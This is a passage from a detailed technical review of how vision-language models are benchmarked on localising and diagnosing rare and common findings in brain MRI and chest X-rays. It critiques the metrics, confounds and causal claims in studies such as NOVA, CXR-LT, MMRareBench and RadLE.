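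Bercea and colleagues describe a collapse onto common diagnoses in the models' answers. They measure it by Shannon entropy, which is high when many labels occur about equally often. A fall of one bit is equivalent to halving the number of equally common labels. The true diagnoses had an entropy of 8.68 bits, while the models' answers had between 7.26 and 7.71 bits.

The first figure, an entropy of 8.68 bits, is too high for 281 labels, which can produce at most log₂ 281, or 8.13 bits. It would require more than 400 different labels, so the calculation probably counted different names for the same disease as different diagnoses. If the models name a disease more consistently than the many doctors who wrote the cases, part of the apparent collapse may be a difference in wording.

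### Single-pass scores of later models

Several later studies have tested other models on NOVA or repeated the original tests, with one request per image and no task-specific training. These include work by Kainz and colleagues, *GAZE*, and *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives their mAP@30 scores beside the original ones.

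| Model | Bercea and colleagues | Kainz and colleagues | Li, Xu and colleagues | *GAZE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 18.1 | – | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | 19.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 20.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | – | 36.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | – | – | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | – | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 21.2 | – |
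| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | – | – | 15.1 | – |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | – | – | 6.6 | – |

None of these scores is clearly higher than the 2025 baseline of 37.7. Qwen3.5-122B scored higher, but by less than the statistical uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Kainz and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 39. Medical training did not help the two medical models shown, which scored well below the larger general models.

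Several entries are less reliable than they look. Gemini 3 Flash failed to return a valid answer for 308 of the 906 images. *GAZE* leaves those images out of the average and attributes the failures to the service that ran the model. *GAZE* also prompts every model for pixel coordinates, which may disadvantage models that normally use another scale. Gemini 3 Flash can also score much higher than 23.9. It reached 46.8 with image-viewing tools, and 58.2 when it could also search medical literature and published images.

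The GPT-4o score is very uncertain. Kainz and colleagues give a test set of 907 images in their table heading, one more than anyone else reports, but the confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from 8 to 30. An interval that wide would be normal for about 50 images. They also cite a published localisation score of 24.49 for GPT-4o, but that number is the mAP@50 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The original study did not test GPT-4o on localisation.

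Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 18 in one study and 29 in another. *GAZE* attributes the difference mainly to its more detailed prompt and its checks on the format of the answer, but notes that its scoring method may also differ. Changing the prompt could therefore affect the score as much as changing the model. The runs in *GAZE* date from March and April 2026, so the table doesn't cover models released later.

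### What the mAP scores measure

The published mAP figures do not all seem to measure the same thing. In the results from Bercea and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B has an mAP@30 of 37.66, which is also its precision as a percentage (406 correct boxes out of 1,078). For Gemini 2.0 Flash, both figures are 20.16. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the mAP@30 is 25.02 and the precision is 22.52, but the two would match if the model had drawn 1,013 false boxes instead of the 1,163 in the table.

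NOVA's original mAP@30 appears to be plain precision, which doesn't count missed abnormalities. This may be because the models gave no confidence scores for ranking their boxes.

The mAP@30 scores from Li, Xu and colleagues look more like recall, the share of abnormalities that the model found. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an older general model, found 102 of 1,068, or 9.55 per cent, and its mAP@30 is 9.55. It drew 242 boxes, so its precision, the share of boxes that were correct, was 42 per cent. If scored by precision, LLaVA would have beaten all three 2025 baselines, but its recall is among the lowest of the models tested.

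This difference is hard to see in Qwen2.5-VL-72B's two mAP scores, 37.7 and 37.0, which are closer than the underlying results. In the original test, the model drew almost exactly as many boxes as there were abnormalities, so its precision and recall were both about 38 per cent. When Li, Xu and colleagues repeated the test, it found 397 abnormalities and drew 525 false boxes, for a precision of 43 per cent and a recall of 37 per cent.

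*GAZE* also notes that the original paper calls its measure "COCO-style" without specifying whether the software pools the boxes from all images or scores each image and averages the scores. *GAZE* averages over images, because this came closest to the published baselines. Under that rule, an image with one lesion gets a perfect score if the model's first box is correct, however many false boxes follow.

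*GAZE* treats NOVA's official scoring code as unpublished and uses a substitute, but the dataset page from Bercea and colleagues has a link labelled "Evaluation Scripts" and says a public leaderboard is "coming soon". Until everyone uses the same code, counts of abnormalities found and false boxes drawn are safer to compare across papers than mAP.

### The 65 per cent gap

The final version of the paper by Bercea and colleagues, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, reports a gap of about 65 per cent between localisation on NOVA and on everyday photographs. The earlier preprint does not include this figure, but it does include the scores from which it was probably calculated. Leading VLMs score between 73 and 92 per cent on photograph collections such as RefCOCO, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an accuracy of 28.5 per cent on NOVA at an IoU threshold of 0.5. That is 63.5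 percentage points below the top of the range, and a relative fall of 61 to 69 per cent, depending on which end of the range is used.

Bercea and colleagues confirm in their slides that the comparison is with RefCOCO. Each RefCOCO request describes one object that is always present in the photograph, such as "the man in the blue shirt", and the model only needs to draw one box. In NOVA, the model is given neither a description of what to look for nor the number of abnormalities. The closest equivalent to RefCOCO would be a request such as "mark the dark areas in the basal ganglia". The published gap does not measure how much better the models would do with that help.

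COCO gives a fairer comparison than RefCOCO because it requires a model to find many objects at once. In Jiang and colleagues' COCO test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 of 64 per cent at a threshold of 0.5. On NOVA, the same model had an F1 of 23 per cent, calculated from Li, Xu and colleagues' counts, even at the easier threshold of 0.3. The gap therefore remains large when COCO replaces RefCOCO, although COCO still uses a known list of objects. Because COCO contains photographs and NOVA contains MRI scans, the comparison also cannot show how much of the gap is due to rare disease.

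### How closely the radiologists agreed

In *Dynamic Decision Learning*, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a plain prompt on 806 of the NOVA images. Its mAP was 41 per cent at a threshold of 0.25 and 25 per cent at 0.5, but only 6.5 per cent at 0.75. This fall is partly due to the model drawing loose boxes. It may also be partly due to the reference boxes, whose edges are inexact when a disease fades gradually into healthy tissue.

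Suppose two residents each draw a 60-by-60-pixel box around the same lesion, but one box is 30 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 1,800 pixels and together cover 5,400, so their IoU is 0.33, just enough for the software to merge them. If the merged box lies halfway between them, each resident's box has an IoU of 0.60 with it. Either resident's box would then pass at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.75, and so would an identical box drawn by a model.

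NOVA averages scores over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and trained readers' boxes might often fail to meet several of these. Establishing what counts as a good score would require grading each resident's boxes in the same way as a model's. Bercea and colleagues plot the agreement between residents, but in the final version they give gaps to human performance only for description (about 40 per cent) and diagnosis (about 20 per cent).

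Disagreement between the residents explains much less of the failure at the 0.3 threshold. In 73 per cent of cases, their boxes evidently overlapped enough that nobody had to adjudicate, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-72B found only 38 per cent of the abnormalities. The comparison is not strict, because one figure counts cases and the other counts abnormalities, and the residents had read the case descriptions. It still suggests that most of the misses at this threshold are model errors.

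### Help from the expert's caption

In the diagnosis task, the expert has already interpreted the image. In the boy's caption, the expert names the affected part of the brain, notes that both sides are involved and identifies the dark areas as calcium. The model then has to work out which disease causes calcium deposits there in a teenager with seizures. The slides list lack of oxygen at birth and carbon monoxide poisoning as possible causes before giving the diagnosis as hypoparathyroidism, a hormone disorder. They also list DeepSeek-R1, a text-only language model, among the models tested.

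*GAZE* measured how much an expert's caption helps with diagnosis. Given the patient's history and the image, Gemini 2.0 Flash named the right disease in 16.9 per cent of cases. Given the history and the caption but no image, it was right in 33.4 per cent. This roughly twofold difference fits the idea that perception is the main obstacle, but the caption may not account for all of it, because the first test also required the model to describe the abnormality and draw a box around it in the same answer.

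Even with the caption, results vary widely between studies. Bercea and colleagues report a Top-1 accuracy of 22.1 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash on this task, while *GAZE* reports 33.4 per cent. *GAZE* also cites a study of the retrieval system RADAR, which found 45.6 per cent before any retrieval. The highest figure is about twice the lowest for the same model and task, so the prompts or the marking must differ.

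Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o both marked the answers and was one of the models tested. It came first in the original test, 1.8 percentage points (about 16 cases) ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Even a slight bias towards its own wording could produce a lead that small. *GAZE* also used GPT-4o as a judge and acknowledges that it did not check how often human experts would agree with GPT-4o's marks.

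### Cases that models may have seen

Eurorad is a public website, so its cases may be in the models' training data. Bercea and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their results as an upper bound on how well the models would do with new cases. Any overlap could inflate the scores, especially for diagnosis, because Eurorad publishes the answer with the images. The boxes were new in 2025, so older models could not have memorised them, though their training data could have included descriptions of where the lesions were. Newer models may have been trained on the boxes too, because the whole dataset is now online.

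However, these scores are not necessarily an upper bound. *GAZE* used the same Gemini model with a different prompt and obtained a localisation score of 29.4 instead of 20.2. An unsuitable prompt can lower a score by more than familiarity raises it, and nobody has measured either effect separately on NOVA.

### One slice instead of a whole scan

An MRI scan usually produces several stacks of slices, each from a different sequence. A radiologist can scroll through a stack to see whether a bright spot is a small lesion or a blood vessel passing through the slice, and can check how the same spot looks on another sequence. NOVA supplies one slice at a time. Bercea and colleagues chose this format because most standard software handles three-dimensional images poorly. A radiologist given the same single image might therefore make some of the mistakes that models make on NOVA.

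The format also makes the task easier because the doctor who wrote the Eurorad case has already picked an image that illustrates it, so the model does not have to search through dozens of normal slices. Every case comes from a patient with a diagnosis, and Bercea and colleagues describe no comparison group of healthy people. NOVA can therefore measure how many false boxes a model draws on ill patients' scans, but not how often it would raise a false alarm about a healthy person.

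## Whether benchmark scores isolate the effect of rarity

VLMs score badly on NOVA, and many NOVA images show rare conditions. These scores do not establish that rarity is the cause, because NOVA has no comparison set of images that show common conditions but are otherwise similar. The images could be hard for the models for other reasons. Results on chest X-rays add to this doubt, because models also misplace findings that radiologists see every day.

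### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Suppose a model finds 70 per cent of large lesions and 20 per cent of small ones, whether the disease is common or rare. In a test set of common diseases, 80 per cent of the lesions are large, so the model finds 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 per cent of all lesions. In a test set of rare diseases, only 30 per cent are large, so it finds 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35 per cent. The scores differ by 25 points even though rarity does not affect how well the model finds lesions of a given size.

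Differences in contrast can be mistaken for an effect of rarity in the same way, since a lesion barely brighter than the tissue around it is hard to see in any disease. The type of image matters too, because a model may have learned from far more photographs and X-rays than MRI slices. The prompt also matters, which may be why the same Gemini model got such different scores on NOVA in different studies. The number of lesions also has to match across the images being compared, because a model asked to mark everything abnormal has more chances to miss something in a scan with six lesions than in a scan with one.

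Whether a comparison should control for features such as lesion size depends on its purpose. Some rare diseases naturally cause faint or diffuse lesions, and a hospital that wants to know how often a model will fail on them should count all of those failures. A developer deciding whether to collect more scans of such a disease needs to know whether training on more of them would improve the model. If the lesions are hard only because they are small, scans of common diseases with small lesions might help just as much, and they are far easier to find.

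Counting errors by type does not isolate the effect of rarity either. In Kainz and colleagues' study, very small lesions accounted for 35 per cent of the errors on NOVA. Size made no difference if 35 per cent of all the lesions are that small, but it made a large difference if only 10 per cent are.

### Common findings in the wrong place

Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, tested three models on nine chest findings, most of them routine in hospitals. They used the test set of CheXlocalize, 668 X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists had outlined each finding. They cropped each image, reduced it to 256 by 256 pixels and divided it into a grid of 64 cells. They told the model that a finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. An answer counted as a hit if the radiologists' outline covered at least half of that cell. For the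 few findings too small to cover half of any cell, any overlap counted.

This task is easier than NOVA's because the model does not have to detect that something is wrong, set the number of boxes or fit their edges.

| Finding | Images | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | MedGemma | Specialist network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (hazy or white lung) | 309 | 20 | 37 | 12 | 50 | 56 |
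| Widened centre of the chest | 297 | 92 | 90 | 29 | 82 | 96 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 177 | 11 | 49 | 9 | 50 | 87 |
| Enlarged heart | 175 | 89 | 72 | 42 | 90 | 97 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 120 | 17 | 40 | 10 | 51 | 72 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 83 | 42 | 64 | 29 | 75 | 77 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 35 | 14 | 40 | 14 | 74 | 51 |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 36 | 36 | 14 | 29 | 85 |
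| Pneumothorax | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 39 | 100 |
| Average of the nine | – | 39 | 50 | 18 | 60 | 80 |

The numbers are hit rates in per cent, and choosing cells at random would average 12. "GPT-4" is a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The specialist network is an image classifier trained on chest X-rays from the same hospital, and its heat map supplied the location. Its results and the radiologists' come from an earlier study that counted a hit when a single point fell inside the outline, so the comparison with the three VLMs is approximate.

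GPT-5 missed three-fifths of the pleural effusions and a similar share of the airspace opacities, although opacity was the most common finding. It did much better on oedema, which appears in about a quarter as many images as opacity. Its highest scores were on the three findings that cover the largest areas, where a random choice would succeed 16 to 20 per cent of the time. It did worst on the two rarest findings, but these also tend to be small or thin, and its 20 per cent score on pneumothorax represents two successes in ten images.

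A finding that always appears in the same place is even easier to locate. GPT-4 located enlarged hearts very well by choosing cells near the middle of the image almost every time. The same tendency led it to place oedema over the heart instead of the lungs. When Gosai and colleagues switched off random sampling, MedGemma chose one of two cells in 97 per cent of its answers, so they ran the main test with sampling on. A model with tendencies like these will score worse on any set of diseases whose position varies, whether the diseases are rare or common.

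The radiologists' scores help to separate a weak model from an ambiguous finding, which is not possible on a benchmark of rare diseases without human scores. GPT-5's hit rate was about the same for consolidation and lung lesions. The radiologists hit lung lesions 85 per cent of the time but consolidation only half the time, presumably because its edges are hard to agree on. GPT-5 was therefore 11 points behind them on consolidation and 49 points behind on lung lesions.

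Gosai and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the images and diseases the same. Adding three solved examples raised MedGemma's average from 18 to 32 per cent, but GPT-5's only from 50 to 52. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step lowered its average to 47. Gemma 3, the general model from which Google built MedGemma, also averaged 18 per cent without examples, so medical training had not helped with the original prompt.

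A radiologist reviewed the misses on front-facing X-rays. On average, GPT-5 placed 6 per cent of its answers in a part of the body where the finding could not plausibly be, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-4 and 30 per cent for MedGemma. Most of GPT-5's misses either touched the finding or lay somewhere it could have been, but both GPT models placed one pneumothorax in the patient's shoulder.

### Nodules and masses

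Radiologists call a rounded spot in the lung a nodule if it measures up to 3 centimetres and a mass if it is larger. Comparing the two comes close to a test of size alone, because the organ and the type of image are the same. XBENCH, by Luo and colleagues, reports separate pointing-game results for each finding, based on the hottest pixel of each heat map. The table gives percentage scores for CARZero, the strongest of the seven models tested, on three collections of chest X-rays.

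| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-Det10 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 99 | – | 76 |
| Consolidation | – | 81 | 77 |
| Mass | 66 | 64 | 38 (with nodules) |
| Nodule | 24 | 23 | 38 (with masses) |
| Pneumothorax | 43 | 36 | 33 |
| Calcification | – | 14 | 26 |

All seven models did worse on nodules than on masses in ChestX-ray14, and CARZero scored lowest on nodules out of all eight findings. The published percentages are consistent with 79 nodules and 85 masses, so scarcity in the test set does not explain the gap. A shortage of training examples is also unlikely to explain so large a gap, because nodules are a routine finding on chest X-rays.

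Image resolution may be part of the reason. Luo and colleagues ran the models on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so if an X-ray covers 40 centimetres, a nodule 1 centimetre wide spans about six pixels. The scoring also adds to the gap, because a mass twice as wide as a nodule has four times the area for the hottest pixel to land in.

A model's score can depend as much on the collection as on the finding. CARZero scored between 33 and 43 per cent on pneumothorax in the three collections above but under 6 per cent in a fourth, SIIM-ACR, which is devoted to pneumothorax. The annotators may have marked the disease more tightly in SIIM-ACR, or the images may have shown subtler cases. The same differences could produce a gap this large between scores for a rare disease in one collection and a common disease in another.

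The scores are almost uninformative for the scarcest findings. On broken collarbones in VinDr-CXR, CARZero scored 100 per cent and the other six models scored 0, which is the pattern a single image would produce.

### Classification by disease frequency

The CXR-LT challenges, a series of chest X-ray competitions, directly compare common and rare findings. "LT" stands for long-tailed, meaning that a few findings make up most cases and many others occur rarely. The first challenge, in 2023, tested known findings, and the 2024 edition added findings for which competitors had no labelled examples. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the third edition.

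Competitors trained their models on 142,928 X-rays from PadChest, with labels extracted automatically from the radiology reports. The models then estimated which of 30 findings appeared in each of 1,400 other images, which radiologists had checked. The main score was mean average precision. For each finding, the evaluators used the model's estimates to rank the images from most to least likely to show it, then measured how close to the top the true cases came. This calculation doesn't use bounding boxes, so a model could win without locating any findings.

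| Share of images with the finding | Winner | Second team | Third team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Under 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Dong and colleagues write that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer, but the scores fit that description only loosely. They drop sharply after the most common group but hardly change between the second and third, even though findings in the third are about ten times rarer. The winner scored highest on the rarest group.

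That last result rests on very few images. The group averages match exactly six findings, including emphysema, pneumothorax and hydropneumothorax (fluid and air together around the lung). On hydropneumothorax, the winner scored 1.000 and the next two teams 0.013 and 0.003. When a finding has only one true case, average precision equals 1 divided by that image's rank, and the six teams' scores on hydropneumothorax fit this pattern. The winner seems to have ranked one image first that other teams ranked far lower. Overall, the winner led the second team by 0.585 to 0.483, but on the other 24 findings their averages were 0.525 and 0.521.

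Like F1, average precision tends to be lower for rarer findings at the same level of skill. A model that ranks the images at random scores roughly the share of images that show the finding. The second part of the challenge, which covered six findings without training labels, illustrates this. Scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, appears in 273 of the 384 test images, so random ranking would score about 0.71. The winner scored 0.88. Only three images show infarction, tissue death from a blocked blood supply, and the winner scored 0.02 on that finding.

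The best average on these six findings was 0.432, against 0.585 on the 30 known ones. This difference does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the findings, their frequencies, the test images and the winning team's model also differed. The six findings were also "unseen" only in the sense that the rules banned labelled examples of them. The rules allowed models that had learned from other X-rays and their reports, and some of those reports may well mention scoliosis.

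Dong and colleagues are more careful about a similar comparison between hospitals. All three teams in the second part scored higher on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health than on those from the Spanish PadChest. The winner scored 0.51 on the American images and 0.44 on the Spanish ones. The researchers warn against concluding that outside images are easier. They had found the 79 American images by searching reports, then kept only those in which radiologists confirmed a finding, which probably favoured clear examples. The mix of findings also differed, with scoliosis making up 80 per cent of the Spanish images and 35 per cent of the American ones.

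A better test of the effect of rarity could start from the same data. The radiologists who annotated the Spanish test images drew boxes around findings with a clear location, but the challenge did not use them. Matching common and rare findings by box size would rule out differences in size, one of the main alternative explanations, although the rarest groups would need many more images.

### Rare diseases without boxes

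MMRareBench tests a wider range of medical work on rare diseases. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MMRareBench*, built it from published case reports whose diagnosis matched an entry in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases. It has 1,756 questions with 7,958 images and covers 403 diseases. Each question belongs to one of four tasks:

- naming the disease
- planning treatment when the diagnosis is known
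- describing findings in different types of image and explaining how they relate
- suggesting the next examinations.

Ning and colleagues tested 23 models, giving each the patient's story and the images. For the diagnosis task, software removed the disease's name and the figure captions. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and reference answers, and Qwen3-VL-235B marked the models' replies against a list of criteria.

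| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Relating images | Next examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 49 | 71 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77 | 29 | 63 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 36 | 55 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 13 | 16 | 43 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58 | 36 | 57 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53 | 9 | 19 | 42 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 50 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 44 | 15 | 27 | 56 |

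The scores run from 0 to 100. The top score for treatment planning was lower than for any other task, and Ning and colleagues call it the hardest. The marking may contribute to this, because treatment answers earned credit only for criteria they met completely, while suggestions for examinations could earn partial credit. The scores also call for caution because Qwen3-VL-235B marked its own answers and GPT-5 answered questions written by a closely related model.

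Medical models came closer to general ones on diagnosis than on relating images. Ning and colleagues suggest that medical training uses up capacity that a model needs for combining evidence. But the best general models are much larger, so the difference could reflect size as well as training. At 32 billion parameters, the medical model Lingshu scored 50 on diagnosis and 9 on relating images, while the general model Qwen2.5-VL scored 47 and 21. These results still fit their explanation, but the gap is much smaller.

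None of the four tasks requires the model to give a box or other coordinates. Even in the image task, where the model must describe what each image shows, it can get credit for a correct description without showing where it would locate the finding.

Models with similar diagnostic scores can differ widely in localisation. Lingshu-32B scored 50 on diagnosis in MMRareBench and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 53, but in Li, Xu and colleagues' NOVA tests they scored 7 and 37 on localisation. The two benchmarks use different cases, and Lingshu may have had little training in writing coordinates, but its weakness in localisation was not apparent from its diagnostic score.

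MMRareBench cannot isolate the effect of rarity on diagnosis, because every disease in it is rare. A model that scores 53 on it might score the same on equally complicated cases of common diseases.

### Difficult cases and missing images

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, is a benchmark of cases chosen for their difficulty. The first edition had 50 cases, made up of CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialist radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent of them correctly, trainees 45 per cent and GPT-5 30 per cent. Two months after the first round of tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 per cent through its website and averaged 57 per cent over three runs through Google's API. Those three runs ranged from 26 to 30 correct answers,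 so differences of a few cases between models mean little.

Difficult cases are not always rare. GPT-5 failed on a case of acute appendicitis, one of the most common surgical emergencies. According to Datta and colleagues, it could not reliably identify the appendix and eventually diagnosed a different bowel problem. Gemini 3 Pro described the appendix's position correctly and made the right diagnosis. GPT-5's failure to locate the appendix probably contributed to its wrong answer, but RadLE scored only the diagnosis.

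The second edition, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests whether models decline to answer when they should. A model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Confident correct answers earn the most points, confident wrong ones lose as many, and declining to answer scores zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and the best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

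Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, close to the radiologists'. The larger gap on the main score therefore comes mostly from confident mistakes and is weak evidence of how well the models read images. The Decoder also reports that open-weight and medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. Any comparison of rare and common diseases would need to separate a model's tendency to guess from its ability to read the image.

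A model's benchmark score may not depend on the image at all. Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) summarises a stress test of six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly without the images, and trivial changes to the prompt could reverse their answers. If a model can easily answer a question about a rare disease from the text alone, a correct answer does not show that it can read the scan.

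The models in that stress test are now out of date. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording, and RadLE shows how quickly scores can rise. But if the text of a question gives away its answer, a better model will probably find it even more easily. A higher score from a newer model therefore doesn't resolve the criticism unless the testers also run the model without the images.

### What each benchmark leaves uncontrolled

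Most of these tests either do not measure localisation or do not compare common and rare conditions. Those that do both do not match the common and rare findings for size or visibility.

| Benchmark | What varies | What it scores | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVA | Brain condition, scanner and MRI sequence | Boxes, descriptions and diagnoses, separately | Lesion size, contrast and number; no matched common conditions |
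| CheXlocalize, as used by Gosai and colleagues | Chest finding, model and prompt | One grid cell per finding | Size and usual position of the finding; very few images of the scarcest ones |
| XBENCH, by Luo and colleagues | Chest finding, collection and CLIP-type model | Heat maps against marked regions | Frequency in training, finding size and annotation style |
| CXR-LT 2026, by Dong and colleagues | Frequency of the finding, and whether it had training labels | Which findings an X-ray shows | Visibility of the finding and the effect of frequency on the score; no boxes scored |
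| MMRareBench, by Ning and colleagues | Rare disease and clinical task | Written answers | Help from the patient's story; no common diseases and no boxes |
| RadLE 2.0, as reported by The Decoder | Difficult case and model | Diagnosis, weighted by confidence | Rarity separately from difficulty; no boxes |
| Stress test summarised by Patient Safety Learning | Presence of the image and wording of the prompt | Answers to medical questions | Rarity; no boxes |

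## Perceptual instability and its link to misplaced boxes

Benchmark scores show that VLMs often misplace boxes, but not why. One proposed cause is perceptual instability, in which a model's reading of an image changes after a small alteration that leaves the finding visible. For example, shifting a brain scan 20 pixels to the right should move the box with it and change nothing else. If the box jumps to another part of the brain, the reading is unstable.

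Li and colleagues built their method, Dynamic Decision Learning (DDL), on the idea that real abnormalities stay in place under such changes, whereas "hallucinated detections drift across views," as they put it in their ICML 2026 poster.

A model's answer can also change when the user rewords the request or when the software samples words randomly. These changes are not perceptual instability, because the image stays the same. Stability also differs from accuracy, since a box that never moves can still be wrong every time. Measuring how far a box moves does not require knowing where the lesion is.

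### Seven altered views and one score

DDL first runs a frozen model on the original image, using a prompt selected by an automated search, and keeps the resulting boxes as reference boxes. It then makes seven altered copies of the image, using rotations of up to 3 degrees, scaling by 0.9 or 1.1, shifts of up to 20 pixels and left-to-right mirroring. It runs the model on each copy and reverses the alteration in the resulting coordinates, so that all the boxes refer to the original image. For example, if a copy is shifted 20 pixels to the right and the model gives 320 for a box's left edge, DDL converts it to 300.

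The software then matches boxes between runs using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two sets. Suppose the original run gave boxes A and B, and an altered view gave P and Q. A overlaps P with an IoU of 0.6 and Q with 0.5, while B overlaps P with 0.5 and Q with only 0.04. The algorithm pairs A with Q and B with P, for a total of 1.0. Although A and P have the highest single overlap, pairing them would leave B with Q and give a total of only 0.64. DDL then discards any pair with an IoU below 0.1.

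Each reference box receives a reliability score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6 × (1 + n) / 8 + 0.4 × (mean IoU of the n matches)

Here n is the number of altered views with a matching box, and the added 1 stands for the original image. The first term measures how often the box recurs, and the second measures how precisely it recurs. Three invented boxes illustrate the score.

| Box | Views matched | Mean IoU of matches | Recurrence term | Precision term | Score |
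|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a lesion, with some movement | 5 of 7 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| On a spot that the model marks once more | 1 of 7 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| On normal anatomy, marked every time | 7 of 7 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

The third box is wrong and has the highest score. It could lie on an eye socket, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B labelled one as a lesion in a NOVA image. Like a tumour, an eye socket stays in the same place relative to the surrounding anatomy when the image is slightly rotated or shifted.

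A model could get a high score without using the image. Suppose it always draws a box 200 pixels wide in the centre of a 480-pixel image. After the software reverses a shift of 20 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the box still overlaps the reference box with an IoU of 0.68. Mirroring does not move the box, and the rotations and changes of scale reduce the overlap less than the shift does. The box would match in all seven views and score above 0.85.

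The matching rule also allows large shifts in position. A box 60 pixels wide that moves 45 pixels sideways still counts as a match, because its IoU with its old position is 0.14. Each score belongs to a reference box, so a lesion that the model missed in the original image gets no score, even if the model finds it in all seven altered views.

### A causal argument in four premises

Li and colleagues go further than using instability as a warning sign. They list it among the "dominant inference-time failure modes" for rare conditions and write of localisation failures "induced by perceptual instability". That is a causal claim, and it rests on four premises:

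1. When a model perceives a lesion, its box stays on the lesion if the image changes slightly.
2. Boxes on rare conditions move.
3. Boxes that move are more often wrong.
4. Making boxes steadier makes them more accurate.

Each premise could be true even if instability were not the main cause of misplaced boxes. The third would also hold if something else made boxes both unstable and misplaced.

### Perceived lesions and steady boxes

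The first premise is plausible for a bright tumour with a sharp edge, but weaker for disease that fades into healthy tissue, where a model might recognise the abnormality every time and still draw its border differently. The residents who annotated NOVA also drew different boxes, which does not mean they missed the lesions.

Some movement may come from how the model processes images. Qwen2.5-VL turns each square of about 28 pixels into one vector, so a 20-pixel shift changes which squares a small lesion falls into. The test can also add a little movement. If the software rotates a box back by 3 degrees and then draws an upright rectangle around it, the rectangle is about 5 per cent wider than the original box. Even a perfectly steady model would get an IoU of only about 0.91 on that view.

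A model can also recognise the target but misplace the box because of a fault in how it handles coordinates. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (2025) traces drifting coordinates to faults in positional encodings, which represent where each part of the image lies. The drift appeared on high-resolution inputs, and the study tested its remedy on computer screenshots. NOVA's images are much smaller, so the same fault may not affect them, but a drifting box does not by itself prove that the model failed to recognise the lesion.

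If the premise were true and perceived lesions always produced steady boxes, a moving box would indicate that the model had not properly perceived a lesion, but a steady box would not indicate that it had.

### Movement on rare and common conditions

Li and colleagues give examples of moving boxes. They also calculated reliability scores on 806 NOVA images and on 293 images from BTD, a public collection of three common types of brain tumour, which allows a comparison between the two sets. All the models are from the Qwen2.5-VL family. The last two columns give the correlation, r, between a box's reliability score and its IoU with the true box. An r of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

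| Parameters | Mean score, NOVA | Mean score, BTD | Mean IoU, NOVA | Mean IoU, BTD | r, NOVA | r, BTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.747 | 0.803 | 0.231 | 0.357 | 0.096 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.331 | −0.037 |
| 32 billion | 0.632 | 0.705 | 0.314 | 0.419 | 0.528 | 0.622 |
| 72 billion | 0.680 | 0.733 | 0.357 | 0.501 | 0.535 | 0.597 |

Boxes on NOVA are less steady than boxes on the common tumours in BTD at every model size, which supports the second premise. But the gap is small, between 0.05 and 0.09. For comparison, one extra matching view adds 0.075 to a score before any change in precision. Localisation accuracy differs more, at least in the largest model, whose mean IoU is 0.50 on BTD and 0.36 on NOVA.

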